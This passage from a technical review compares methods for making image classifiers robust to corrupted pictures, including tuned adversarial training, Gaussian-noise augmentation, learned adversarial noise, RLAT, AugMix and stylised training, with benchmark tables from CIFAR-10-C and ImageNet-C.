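Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 at radii from 1/255 to 12/255, in steps of 1/255. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C peaked at 82.0% with a radius of 2/255, then fell to 75.5% at 8/255 and 69.4% at 12/255. A wider and deeper network, WideResNet-28-10, also did best at 2/255, with 84.0%. Their ResNet-18 with ordinary training reached only 85.6% on clean images and 66.0% on corrupted ones. This weak baseline exaggerates the gains over ordinary training but doesn't affect the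 comparison between radii.

The best training radius for resisting attacks differs from the best one for corrupted images. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, Sridhar and colleagues' ResNet-18 had 19.4% accuracy when trained at 2/255 and 48.8% when trained at 8/255. A developer who expects both attacks and bad weather therefore has to give up some accuracy on one of them.

The radius explains only part of the disagreement. Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network was trained with a radius of 8/255 and still gained 4.6 points on CIFAR-10-C. Kireev and colleagues attribute this difference to the network and the training settings. The data set also matters. On ImageNet-100, even the best radius adds less than one point, so tuning removes the harm that Rusak and colleagues saw on ImageNet images but brings almost no benefit.

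### Noise in training and noise in the test

Adding Gaussian noise to half the training images gives the best score in the table on both data sets. The comparison favours this method because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions. Kireev and colleagues print these results in grey for that reason. They warn that removing only Gaussian noise from the test would not remove this advantage, since training on it also helps with shot and impulse noise.

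Their results for single corruptions on CIFAR-10-C make a fairer comparison possible. The last row averages the 12 corruptions that are not noise:

| Corruption | Ordinary | L2 adversarial | Noise on every picture | Noise on half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 82.3% | 72.0% | 82.2% |
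| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 90.2% | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 78.7% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 58.4% | 66.3% |
| Average without noise | 80.1% | 83.8% | 79.4% | 83.9% |

Half-noise augmentation beats adversarial training by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10-C, but the two tie when the three kinds of noise are excluded. Without those three, augmentation with noise on every picture does slightly worse than ordinary training.

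On ImageNet, noise augmentation also helps with corruptions other than noise. Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued its training with Gaussian noise added to half of the images in each batch. At the best noise level, σ = 0.5, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. On the corruptions other than noise, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%.

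Ford and colleagues found smaller gains from noise on ImageNet, but the files used for testing affected their results. The published ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, so compression slightly alters each one. A network trained with noise scored 57% on the most severe Gaussian noise when the test program added the noise directly, but 10% on the published files. Ford and colleagues also trained from scratch, whereas Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network and report worse results when training from scratch.

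Both methods lose accuracy on fog and contrast, probably because these corruptions change broad patterns of light and dark more than fine detail. Kireev and colleagues found this loss even at their smallest L2 radius, 0.01, where accuracy on contrast fell from 76.4% to 72.3%. Accuracy on frost was highest at a radius of around 0.05 and accuracy on impulse noise at 0.5, so the overall optimum of 0.1 is a compromise that depends on which corruptions the benchmark contains.

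### Overfitting to one noise level

Adding noise to half of the training images beats adding it to all of them by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 8.5 points on ImageNet-100-C. A likely reason is that the noisy copies of an image all lie at about the same distance from the original, so training only on them leaves the loss at other distances uncontrolled.

Kireev and colleagues checked this by adding noise of increasing strength to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and measuring the average loss. For a network trained with noise of σ = 0.05 on every picture, the loss was lowest when the test noise was slightly weaker than 0.05. It was higher for stronger noise, as expected, but also for weaker noise. The network had adapted to a particular amount of noise, which Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting.

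Mixing in clean images adds the centre of the sphere to the training data, so the network has to classify correctly there as well as on the surface. On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2% and allowed stronger noise (σ = 0.1).

However, training on a mix of clean and noisy pictures does not ensure that the network does well at noise levels between zero and the level used in training. On ImageNet-100, the half-noise network had a loss about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.2 as at σ = 0.45, so including clean pictures is not a complete cure at the larger image size. Adding noise to every picture gave lower corruption accuracy on ImageNet-100 than ordinary training at all ten noise levels tested. The smallest level, 0.001, did best.

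An alternative is to vary the noise level. Ford and colleagues drew a new σ for each picture, between zero and a maximum. Rusak and colleagues drew σ from the five levels that ImageNet-C uses, and accuracy on the corruptions other than noise was 45.2%, compared with 47.1% for a fixed σ of 0.5. All five levels are below 0.5, so the lower accuracy could be due to varying the noise level or to using weaker noise.

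Adversarial training shows no such overfitting, and Kireev and colleagues found no benefit from mixing clean images into it. They suggest this is because its perturbations are much smaller. Their best L2 radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.1, while Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 has an L2 norm of about 2.8. Training so close to the original image leaves little room for the network to perform poorly on images between the original and the perturbed one.

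It is harder to explain why such a small training radius helps with corruptions that change a picture much more. The most severe fog in CIFAR-10-C changes a picture by an L2 distance of about 10, a hundred times the training radius, and the most severe Gaussian noise by about 5. For noise, the flat-boundary argument plausibly explains this, because moving the boundary slightly further away sharply reduces errors among distant random points. Kireev and colleagues think something similar happens for other corruptions, but the losses on fog and contrast show that the argument does not extend to all of them.

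They also tested whether a smoother loss would be enough to explain the gain from L2 adversarial training. Gradient regularisation penalises the network when small pixel changes would alter the loss sharply, and for tiny perturbations it is mathematically equivalent to both noise augmentation and adversarial training. It reached 78.3% on CIFAR-10-C, so it accounts for less than half of that gain.

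Sridhar and colleagues offer a different explanation for the advantage of small radii. Many units in a network switch on when their input rises above zero, so a large corruption can switch a unit on or off if its input is close to zero. In the networks trained at smaller radii, the average input to the last of these units was further from zero. This fits the accuracy results, but Sridhar and colleagues did not change the inputs independently of the radius, so the cause is uncertain.

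### Learning the worst noise distribution

Rusak and colleagues combined random noise with an adversarial search in a method they call adversarial noise training (ANT). Instead of finding the worst change for each picture, ANT looks for the noise distribution that does the most damage on average:

max over φ of E[ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)], where δ is drawn from p_φ and ‖δ‖₂ = ε

The average is over both images and noise draws. A second, very small network called the generator, with weights φ, produces the distribution p_φ. It takes Gaussian noise and transforms it, value by value, into noise with a different distribution. In the basic version, each pixel's noise is independent of its neighbours', so the generator cannot produce a pattern fitted to a particular image. It can, for example, learn to change most pixels very little and a few a lot.

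Training alternates between updating the generator to raise the classifier's loss and updating the classifier to lower it. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% receives noise from the current generator, and 20% receives noise from earlier generators so that the classifier stays robust to it. Rusak and colleagues also start a new generator from scratch three times per pass through the data, because an old one can get stuck producing noise that no longer harms the classifier's performance. Without the earlier generators, accuracy on ImageNet-C dropped by about two points.

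The learned noise is much more damaging than Gaussian noise. An ordinary ResNet-50 failed on a typical picture when Gaussian noise reached an L2 norm of 39.0, but learned noise caused failure at only 16.2. After ANT, the classifier withstood learned noise up to a norm of about 95, compared with about 32 after training on Gaussian noise.

These large gains carry over only weakly to the rest of the benchmark:

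| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| ANT, independent pixels | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| ANT, neighbouring pixels linked | 50.4% | 47.0% |

On corruptions other than noise, ANT beats well-tuned Gaussian noise by at most 0.6 points. The version of ANT that links neighbouring pixels can produce small blobs, and its accuracy on snow is 39%, against 35% with Gaussian noise, but its average is no better. On MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, Gaussian noise and ANT both reached 92.4%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from choosing the right amount of noise, and searching for a worse kind adds little.

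Neither Gaussian-noise augmentation nor ANT gives much protection against adversarial attacks. A PGD attack with an L-infinity radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one colour step, left the ordinary ResNet-50 with 18.1% accuracy, the Gaussian-noise network with 28.1% and the ANT network with 28.6%. An adversarially trained network kept 58.5%, close to its clean accuracy of 60.5%.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Training Data Perturbations*, measured robustness to noise and to attacks separately, using one test set of digits with Gaussian noise and another with FGSM attacks. Each set covers 24 perturbation strengths, up to an L2 distance of 12. They added 20,000 noisy images to the 60,000 clean training images and varied the strength of the noise. As the training noise got stronger, one of their two networks, a version of AlexNet, improved steadily on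 noisy digits, from below 90% accuracy to nearly 100%. Its accuracy under attack also improved but never passed 40%.

The other network, the older and smaller LeNet-5, gave erratic results. Wang and colleagues used the same training settings at every noise level, and at some levels the network failed to fit even the training data. Its swings in accuracy therefore reflect those settings more than the noise, but its accuracy under attack never exceeded 40%, the same ceiling as for the first network. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and have few classes, so the exact figures will not carry over to photographs, but the pattern agrees with the ImageNet results of Rusak and colleagues.

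### Measuring the change as a viewer might

Adversarial training did better with an L2 limit than with an L-infinity limit, so Kireev and colleagues looked for a distance that fits corruptions even better. Even fairly harmless brightening produces a large L2 distance, and for elastic distortion the L2 distance shrinks as the severity rises.

They turned to LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares two pictures by what happens to them inside a trained network:

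d(x, x′)² = Σₗ αₗ ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′)‖²

Here φₗ(x) is the output of layer l for picture x, and αₗ is the weight given to that layer. On most types of corruption, but not on noise, LPIPS follows a standard network's error rate more closely than L2 distance does.

Finding the worst picture within an LPIPS limit is slow, because keeping a change within the limit means solving another optimisation problem through the network. Relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT) drops the requirement that the change must come from an actual picture. For each training picture, the program does the following:

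1. Run the picture through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and to the outputs of several internal layers.
2. Add a change along the gradient at each of these places, with a separate L2 limit for each.
3. Run the picture through again with all the changes in place, and update the weights to lower the resulting loss.

RLAT trains the network to tolerate altered internal values, even though perhaps no picture would produce them. It reached 84.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 0.7 points more than L2 adversarial training, and three runs with different random starts varied by about 0.2 points. Fast PAT, an earlier perceptual method designed to follow the LPIPS limit more closely, reached 80.6%. On ImageNet-100-C, RLAT scored 48.8%, 0.4 points more than L2 training, a difference that could easily be chance.

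RLAT is more useful when added to data augmentation. The next table gives corruption accuracy for several augmentations with and without RLAT. AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of a picture, and its optional consistency term penalises the network for giving these versions different predictions. DeepAugment distorts pictures with an image-processing network, and stylised training repaints them with the textures of artworks.

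| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C | With RLAT | ImageNet-100-C | With RLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring and cropping only | 74.6% | 84.1% | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepAugment | 85.3% | 87.8% | – | – |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 88.5% | 52.3% | 54.8% |
| AugMix with consistency term | 88.6% | 89.6% | 59.3% | 61.1% |
| Stylised pictures | – | – | 53.7% | 54.3% |
| ANT, neighbouring pixels linked | – | – | 57.7% | 58.3% |

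RLAT improves every row, by 0.6 to 2.5 points where a strong augmentation is already used. The two approaches evidently correct partly different errors. But AugMix alone beats RLAT alone on both data sets, so AugMix is the better choice for a developer who can use only one method.

Plain L2 adversarial training can supply part of the gain from combining adversarial training with AugMix. Without the consistency term, AugMix with L2 training reached 88.3% on CIFAR-10-C, almost the same as the 88.5% it reached with RLAT, the perceptual method. With the term, RLAT's gain was smaller, from 88.6% to 89.6%, and L2 training reached only 89.0%, less than half of that gain.

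### Confidence on corrupted pictures

A network gives each label a probability, and a user may want to rely on its prediction only when that probability is high. A well-calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The expected calibration error measures how far a network is from this ideal. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence (15 groups in this study), weighted by group size.

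On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues measured a calibration error of 16.6% for ordinary training, 10.5% for L2 adversarial training and 9.9% for RLAT. Half-noise augmentation did slightly better, at 9.1%, and AugMix reached 6.9%, or 4.5% with RLAT added. The networks were too confident, and rescaling all the probabilities with a single number fitted on clean pictures partly corrects this. Rescaling cut the error to 11.3% for ordinary training and 5.1% for RLAT, so adversarial training still had an advantage.

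The results on ImageNet-100-C are less favourable for adversarial training. L-infinity training raised the calibration error from 10.0% to 12.4%, and RLAT lowered it only to 9.1%. Half-noise augmentation reached 6.1%, and AugMix with the consistency term reached 1.9% without adversarial training.

Calibration should also be judged alongside accuracy, because a network that gave all ten classes a probability of 10% would be perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set but useless as a classifier. On CIFAR-10-C, calibration error kept falling as the radius grew, even where accuracy was falling too.

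### Beyond synthetic corruptions

Kireev and colleagues tested the same ImageNet-100 networks on the matching classes of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and on stylised versions of the test photographs:

| Training | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.9% | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| L2 adversarial | 5.5% | 33.2% | 17.7% |
| RLAT | 6.3% | 33.1% | 17.7% |
| Noise on half the pictures | 5.7% | 32.6% | 18.9% |
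| AugMix | 5.5% | 31.5% | 20.1% |

Half-noise augmentation, which raised accuracy on corrupted images by 7.7 points, slightly lowered it on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. No method was best on all three sets, and most of the differences are too small to mean much. AugMix gained 3.5 points on stylised images but lost 1.7 on ImageNet-R. RLAT helped most when combined with stylised training, raising accuracy on ImageNet-R from 35.1% to 37.0%. Kireev and colleagues chose all settings for ImageNet-100-C, so different settings might have done better on these sets.

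### Larger and newer networks

The evidence on the training radius comes mainly from small networks. Kireev and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 comparison on WideResNet-28-10, where ordinary training scored 75.6%, L2 adversarial training 85.5% and RLAT 85.9%. The benefit therefore also holds for a larger network of the same family, but this is weak evidence about large networks trained on web-scale data. Newer work on corruptions often still uses smaller networks and data sets. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026), for example, compares methods on ResNet-50 and reports results on ImageNet-100.

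Newer results are harder to compare because the terminology is changing. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses "adversarial training" to mean further training a network on images with Gaussian noise or blur. The noise and blur do not depend on the network, so this report classes the method as data augmentation.

Larger networks and more training data can also reduce corruption errors. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports ImageNet-C scores, where lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 39.3, and a large vision transformer trained on a much bigger version of ImageNet scored 21.3. Among networks trained on captioned pictures from the web, one large model scored 21.7, but a smaller one trained on 400 million pictures scored 38.4, hardly better than ResNet-50. A network that scores near 21 has fewer corruption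 errors left to remove, so adversarial training with a small radius or added noise may well help it less than it helped ResNet-18.

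## Augmentation against blur, weather and other structured corruptions

Noise augmentation and adversarial training usually raise accuracy on noisy and blurred pictures but lower it on foggy ones. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, attribute this difference to how finely each corruption varies across the picture. Their explanation suggests training on many kinds of alteration instead of one.

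### Corruptions on a frequency scale

Any digital picture is a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own direction, spacing and strength. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern. Patterns with wide stripes have a low frequency and make up the broad areas of light and dark. Patterns with stripes one pixel wide have the highest frequency and contribute to fine detail and sharp edges.

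In a row of four pixels, adding 0.1 to every pixel is a change of the lowest frequency, while changing them by +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1 is a change of the highest. Both changes have an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.2, so a perturbation radius in either norm does not distinguish between them.

To place a corruption C on this scale, Yin and colleagues subtract the original picture x from the corrupted one and measure how much of the difference is fine detail:

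high-frequency share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² ÷ ‖C(x) − x‖²

The filter H removes slowly varying patterns. It keeps 729 of the 1,024 patterns in each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture, so noise that is equally strong at every frequency has a high-frequency share of about 0.71.

Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, so Gaussian noise is a high-frequency change by comparison. Many kinds of blur are also high-frequency changes, because they mainly remove fine detail. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter the low frequencies.

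### Why noise and blur improve while fog gets worse

Ordinary networks rely on fine detail that people barely notice. Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on pictures from which they had filtered out the broad patterns, and it still reached over 50% accuracy. Networks that rely on fine detail make mistakes when a corruption disturbs it.

Gaussian noise in training probably drowns out much of this detail, which is weak in photographs, but leaves the stronger broad patterns usable. Adversarial training also discourages reliance on fine detail, because attacks on an ordinary network are richer in high frequencies than photographs are. The network then depends more on broad patterns, which fog alters.

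The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for a WideResNet-28-10. The low-pass network uses a fixed filter to remove fine detail from every input and was trained without noise or attacks. AutoAugment is a mixture of transformations that an automated search selected for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because the test includes both.

| Test pictures | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
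|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 91.6% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
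| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

The low-pass results are good evidence for the frequency explanation, because removing fine detail is enough to raise accuracy on noise, blur and pixelation and lower it on fog and contrast. A high-pass filter, which removes broad patterns, had the opposite effect on ImageNet. According to the appendix of *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, it raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, but lowered it on shot noise from 42.9% to 38.4%.

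Yin and colleagues also added noise with a fixed L2 norm of 8 in chosen frequency bands. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network. With high-frequency noise, those two did far better than the ordinary network.

The contrast result is weaker evidence about adversarial training than the fog result. The adversarially trained network is 5.3 points less accurate than the ordinary network on contrast, but it is also 9 points less accurate on clean images, so a general loss of accuracy could explain the whole difference. On fog it is 17.3 points less accurate, a much larger gap than on clean images.

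Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on the measure. It raises average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%, but its mean corruption error is 108, which is worse than the ordinary network's baseline of 100. This measure divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error and averages the ratios, so corruptions that the ordinary network handles well can affect it heavily. On brightness, for example, adversarial training raises the error rate from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of about 2.6.

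### Fog-like noise does not help with fog

Frequency is not the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency noise can reduce accuracy on fog, which is also a low-frequency corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise", random noise with the same typical strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the most severe.

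They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies, where photographs contain little, but cannot ignore low ones without losing much of what it needs to recognise objects. The noise may also imitate fog poorly, since it matches the strength of each wave pattern but not how the patterns combine into patches of haze.

AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, even with brightness and contrast changes removed from its operations. Training on varied alterations therefore seems to improve robustness to fog more than training on noise of the right frequency. However, Yin and colleagues found that the AutoAugment network is less robust than the ordinary one at some frequencies.

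### How AugMix builds a training picture

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, developed a method that produces this variety without a search. Simply applying many operations in a row gives variety too, but the picture soon becomes unrealistic. AugMix instead blends several short chains of operations with the original:

1. Draw three random weights that add up to 1.
2. For each of three chains, pick one to three operations, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing the number of colour levels. Draw a random strength for each operation that has one, and apply them in order to the original.
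3. Multiply each chain's result by its weight and add the three together.
4. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and blend m parts of the original with 1 − m parts of the mixture.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the three chains produce the values 200, 40 and 100, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mixture is 100 + 12 + 20 = 132. With m = 0.25, the final value is 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 132 = 124.

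Hendrycks and colleagues did not train with contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness, noise or blur operations, to keep the training operations separate from the test corruptions.

AugMix also adds a consistency term to the loss. The program makes two altered copies of each picture and runs all three versions through the network, which gives three lists of class probabilities: p₁ for the original, and p₂ and p₃ for the copies. Their average is M. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the three lists are from that average:

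JS = ⅓ (KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M] + KL[p₃‖M])

KL[p‖M] is the sum over classes of p · log(p/M). The full loss is the ordinary classification loss on the original picture plus a constant times JS.

Suppose a two-class network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.9 on one copy and 0.3 on the other. The average is 0.7 and JS is about 0.19. JS would be zero if all three probabilities were 0.9, but also if the network were equally wrong on all three versions, so training still needs the classification loss to learn the right label.

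AugMix cut the average error rate of four types of network on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%. Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, cut it to 23.5%, and adversarial training cut it to 27.2%. This comparison probably understates the benefit of adversarial training, since Kireev and colleagues gained nearly nine points from it after tuning the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-100-C, a version with 100 classes, AugMix cut the error rate from 55.6% to 38.3%, while adversarial training left it almost unchanged at 55.2%.

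### DeepAugment and stylised pictures

*The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, introduces DeepAugment, which passes each training photograph through an image-processing network while distorting the values inside that network. This can change colours, textures and outlines in ways that are hard to specify as operations on pixels.

*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to make stylised pictures. A pre-trained network turns a photograph and a painting into internal values arranged in channels. In each channel, the program shifts and rescales the photograph's values so that their mean and standard deviation equal the painting's. Another network turns the result back into a picture.

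The objects keep their outlines, but their textures become arbitrary, so the classifier has to recognise shapes. Noise and similar corruptions tend to disturb shapes less than textures.

### Similarity between training alterations and test corruptions

AugMix contains no blur operation, but overlaying slightly shifted copies of a picture looks much like motion blur. Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with one type of operation at a time, overlaying the altered copies in the same way, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric operations such as shifts helped considerably, but colour operations did not help.

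To measure similarity, Mintun and colleagues describe each alteration by its average effect on the internal values of a network trained with only default augmentation:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

Here t is the alteration, and f̂(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

min over sampled alterations a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

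where c stands for random draws of the corruption. They sampled 100,000 alterations per method and kept only the closest.

They use the closest alteration because a few similar training pictures are enough to keep errors low. In one experiment they trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested on impulse noise. Errors stayed low until the share of training pictures with impulse noise was almost zero. The distance between the average alteration and the average corruption grew steadily as that share fell, so it predicted errors poorly.

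Mintun and colleagues then trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so closer methods generally led to fewer errors. Brightness was an exception, and for AutoAugment, distance also did not predict errors on fog.

The ten corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar were chosen to be unlike those of ImageNet-C, so results on them show how much of each method's gain depends on similarity between the training augmentation and the test corruptions. The table gives gains for ResNet-50, measured as the reduction in error compared with default augmentation. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a random square of the picture, and ANT is the learned noise of Rusak and colleagues.

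| Method | Error on ImageNet-C | Gain | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 58.1% | – | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 3.1 | 55.7% | 2.0 |
| Stylised pictures | 52.4% | 5.7 | 55.8% | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 8.8 | 56.6% | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 8.9 | 52.4% | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 9.3 | 53.9% | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 11.5 | 51.0% | 6.7 |
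| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 17.1 | 48.3% | 9.4 |

Every method gains less on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are almost equal on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth of its gain and AugMix keeps more than half. Greater difficulty does not explain the smaller gains, because five networks whose robustness comes mainly from architecture or extra data did not consistently do worse on the new corruptions, and some did better.

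The gains also varied widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. DeepAugment with AugMix cut errors by 31 points on one kind of striped noise but by only about two on "inverse sparkles". AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had almost no average gain if two of the ten corruptions had been left out.

A high score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence of general robustness unless the method also does well on corruptions unlike its training alterations. Mintun and colleagues liken the alterations to training examples in ordinary machine learning and the corruption types to test examples. By that comparison, both sets are tiny, and researchers need a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test.

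The distance measure is imperfect: it places one new corruption far from impulse noise, although the two are much alike. Still, the results support broad augmentation when the shift is unknown, because adding alterations unlike the shift usually lowers accuracy only slightly as long as similar ones remain in the mix.

### Robustness to attacks and to common perturbations

Laugros and colleagues tested whether augmentation against structured corruptions also protects a network from attacks, and whether adversarial training protects it from structured corruptions. They used a ResNet-18 and five broad ImageNet classes (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish) of 10,000 pictures each.

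They began with 17 common perturbations and dropped JPEG compression and reduced colour precision, which barely affected the network. Training on one kind of noise also protected against the other kinds, and the same was true of blur, so they kept only one kind of each. Ten perturbations remained, including occlusion, rotation, translation and contrast loss.

One network trained on all ten. Four others trained on adversarial examples, each using a different attack, with radii equivalent to about 1/255 to 13/255. The table gives accuracy on perturbed images divided by accuracy on clean images. In the attack row, PGD used the gradients of the network being tested.

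| Perturbation | Ordinary | All ten perturbations | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Average of all ten | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| PGD attack | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. The results support this for augmentation, which gave no useful protection against attacks. For adversarial training, the averages are equal at 0.85 only because large gains on noise and blur happen to cancel out losses on contrast, brightness and translation across the ten perturbations. The same network could come out ahead on a benchmark with more types of noise and blur, such as ImageNet-C. It is fairer to say that adversarial training changes which common perturbations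 a network can handle, roughly as the frequency analysis predicts.

### The flat-minima account

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) offers a single theory for corruptions and attacks. A minimum is flat if small changes to the network's weights barely raise the loss. To a first approximation, a small change to the input has the same effect on the output as some small change to the weights. A network with low loss on every picture close to a training picture should therefore be at a flat minimum, which earlier theory links to better results on new data.

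The argument assumes that the augmentation can produce every sufficiently small change to a picture. Strictly speaking, AugMix cannot, because it makes only a few random choices per picture and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. The error bound also contains a term for the distance between the clean and shifted data, which augmentation does not reduce and which is probably large for corrupted pictures. The bound also does not explain why the results differ between fog and blur.

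Yoo and Yoon tested five augmentations. They measured closeness as the share of altered CIFAR-100 pictures within an L2 distance of 0.5 of the original. PixMix blends pictures with fractals and similar patterns, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations. The error columns are for a WideResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

| Training | Share close to the original | CIFAR-10-C error | ImageNet-C error | CIFAR-10 error under L2 attack |
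|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 30.5% | 69.4% | 77.7% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 15.2% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 19.7% | 66.9% | 76.3% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 10.6% | 61.5% | 65.2% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 31.9% | 56.7% | 91.1% |
| Stylised pictures | 0% | 30.5% | 75.5% | 91.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the methods that produce almost no images close to the original do not help, which fits the theory. But Yoo and Yoon's results contradict their further claim that denser coverage brings larger gains. PixMix produces far fewer such images than AugMix but has lower error in all three columns. On ImageNet, DeepAugment and AugMix have almost the same density near the original, yet DeepAugment lowers the error by 12.7 points and AugMix by 0.03.

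None of the augmentations meaningfully protects against L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the error rate was 98.5% with ordinary training and over 99% with every augmentation. The modest gains under L2 attack therefore do not amount to general adversarial robustness.

Yoo and Yoon also trained a network on FGSM examples at 8/255. Its CIFAR-10-C error was 24.1%, between those of ordinary training and AugMix. Adding AugMix lowered the error to 15.4%, no better than AugMix alone. PGD at the training radius still made the FGSM-trained network misclassify 94.6% of pictures. This suggests that the adversarial training had failed, as one-step training sometimes does, so these results are weak evidence about adversarial training that works.

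### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best recent CIFAR-10-C results come from combining several augmentations. Siedel and colleagues train on real images and a million synthetic ones from an image generator, and give some of each the style of randomly chosen paintings. They also erase patches, add types of noise that do not occur in the test, and apply TrivialAugment, which picks a standard operation at random. The strongest earlier method, NoisyMix, combines AugMix and its consistency loss with noise and blending inside the network.

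The table gives accuracy for a WideResNet-28-4. The last two networks trained for longer, with 600 passes through the data.

| Training | Clean CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 94.6% | 71.6% | 70.5% |
| AugMix | 95.8% | 86.6% | 82.5% |
| TrivialAugment | 96.8% | 87.1% | 84.3% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 95.4% | 88.7% | 83.8% |
| NoisyMix | 96.9% | 92.8% | – |
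| Stylised synthetic pictures, full combination | 97.0% | 93.5% | 88.4% |

The new method's lead over NoisyMix was small on CIFAR-10-C, and with shorter training both methods reached 92.4%. On TinyImageNet-C, which has 200 classes, the new method reached about 50% and NoisyMix 41%.

Most of the improvement comes from the augmentations, not the synthetic pictures. On CIFAR-100-C, default augmentation reached 48.8%, synthetic pictures alone 52.0%, and stylisation with TrivialAugment 70.1%. Adding synthetic pictures to those two raised the score only to 71.6%. Synthetic pictures contributed more on TinyImageNet-C, where they raised the same combination from 44.4% to 48.0%.

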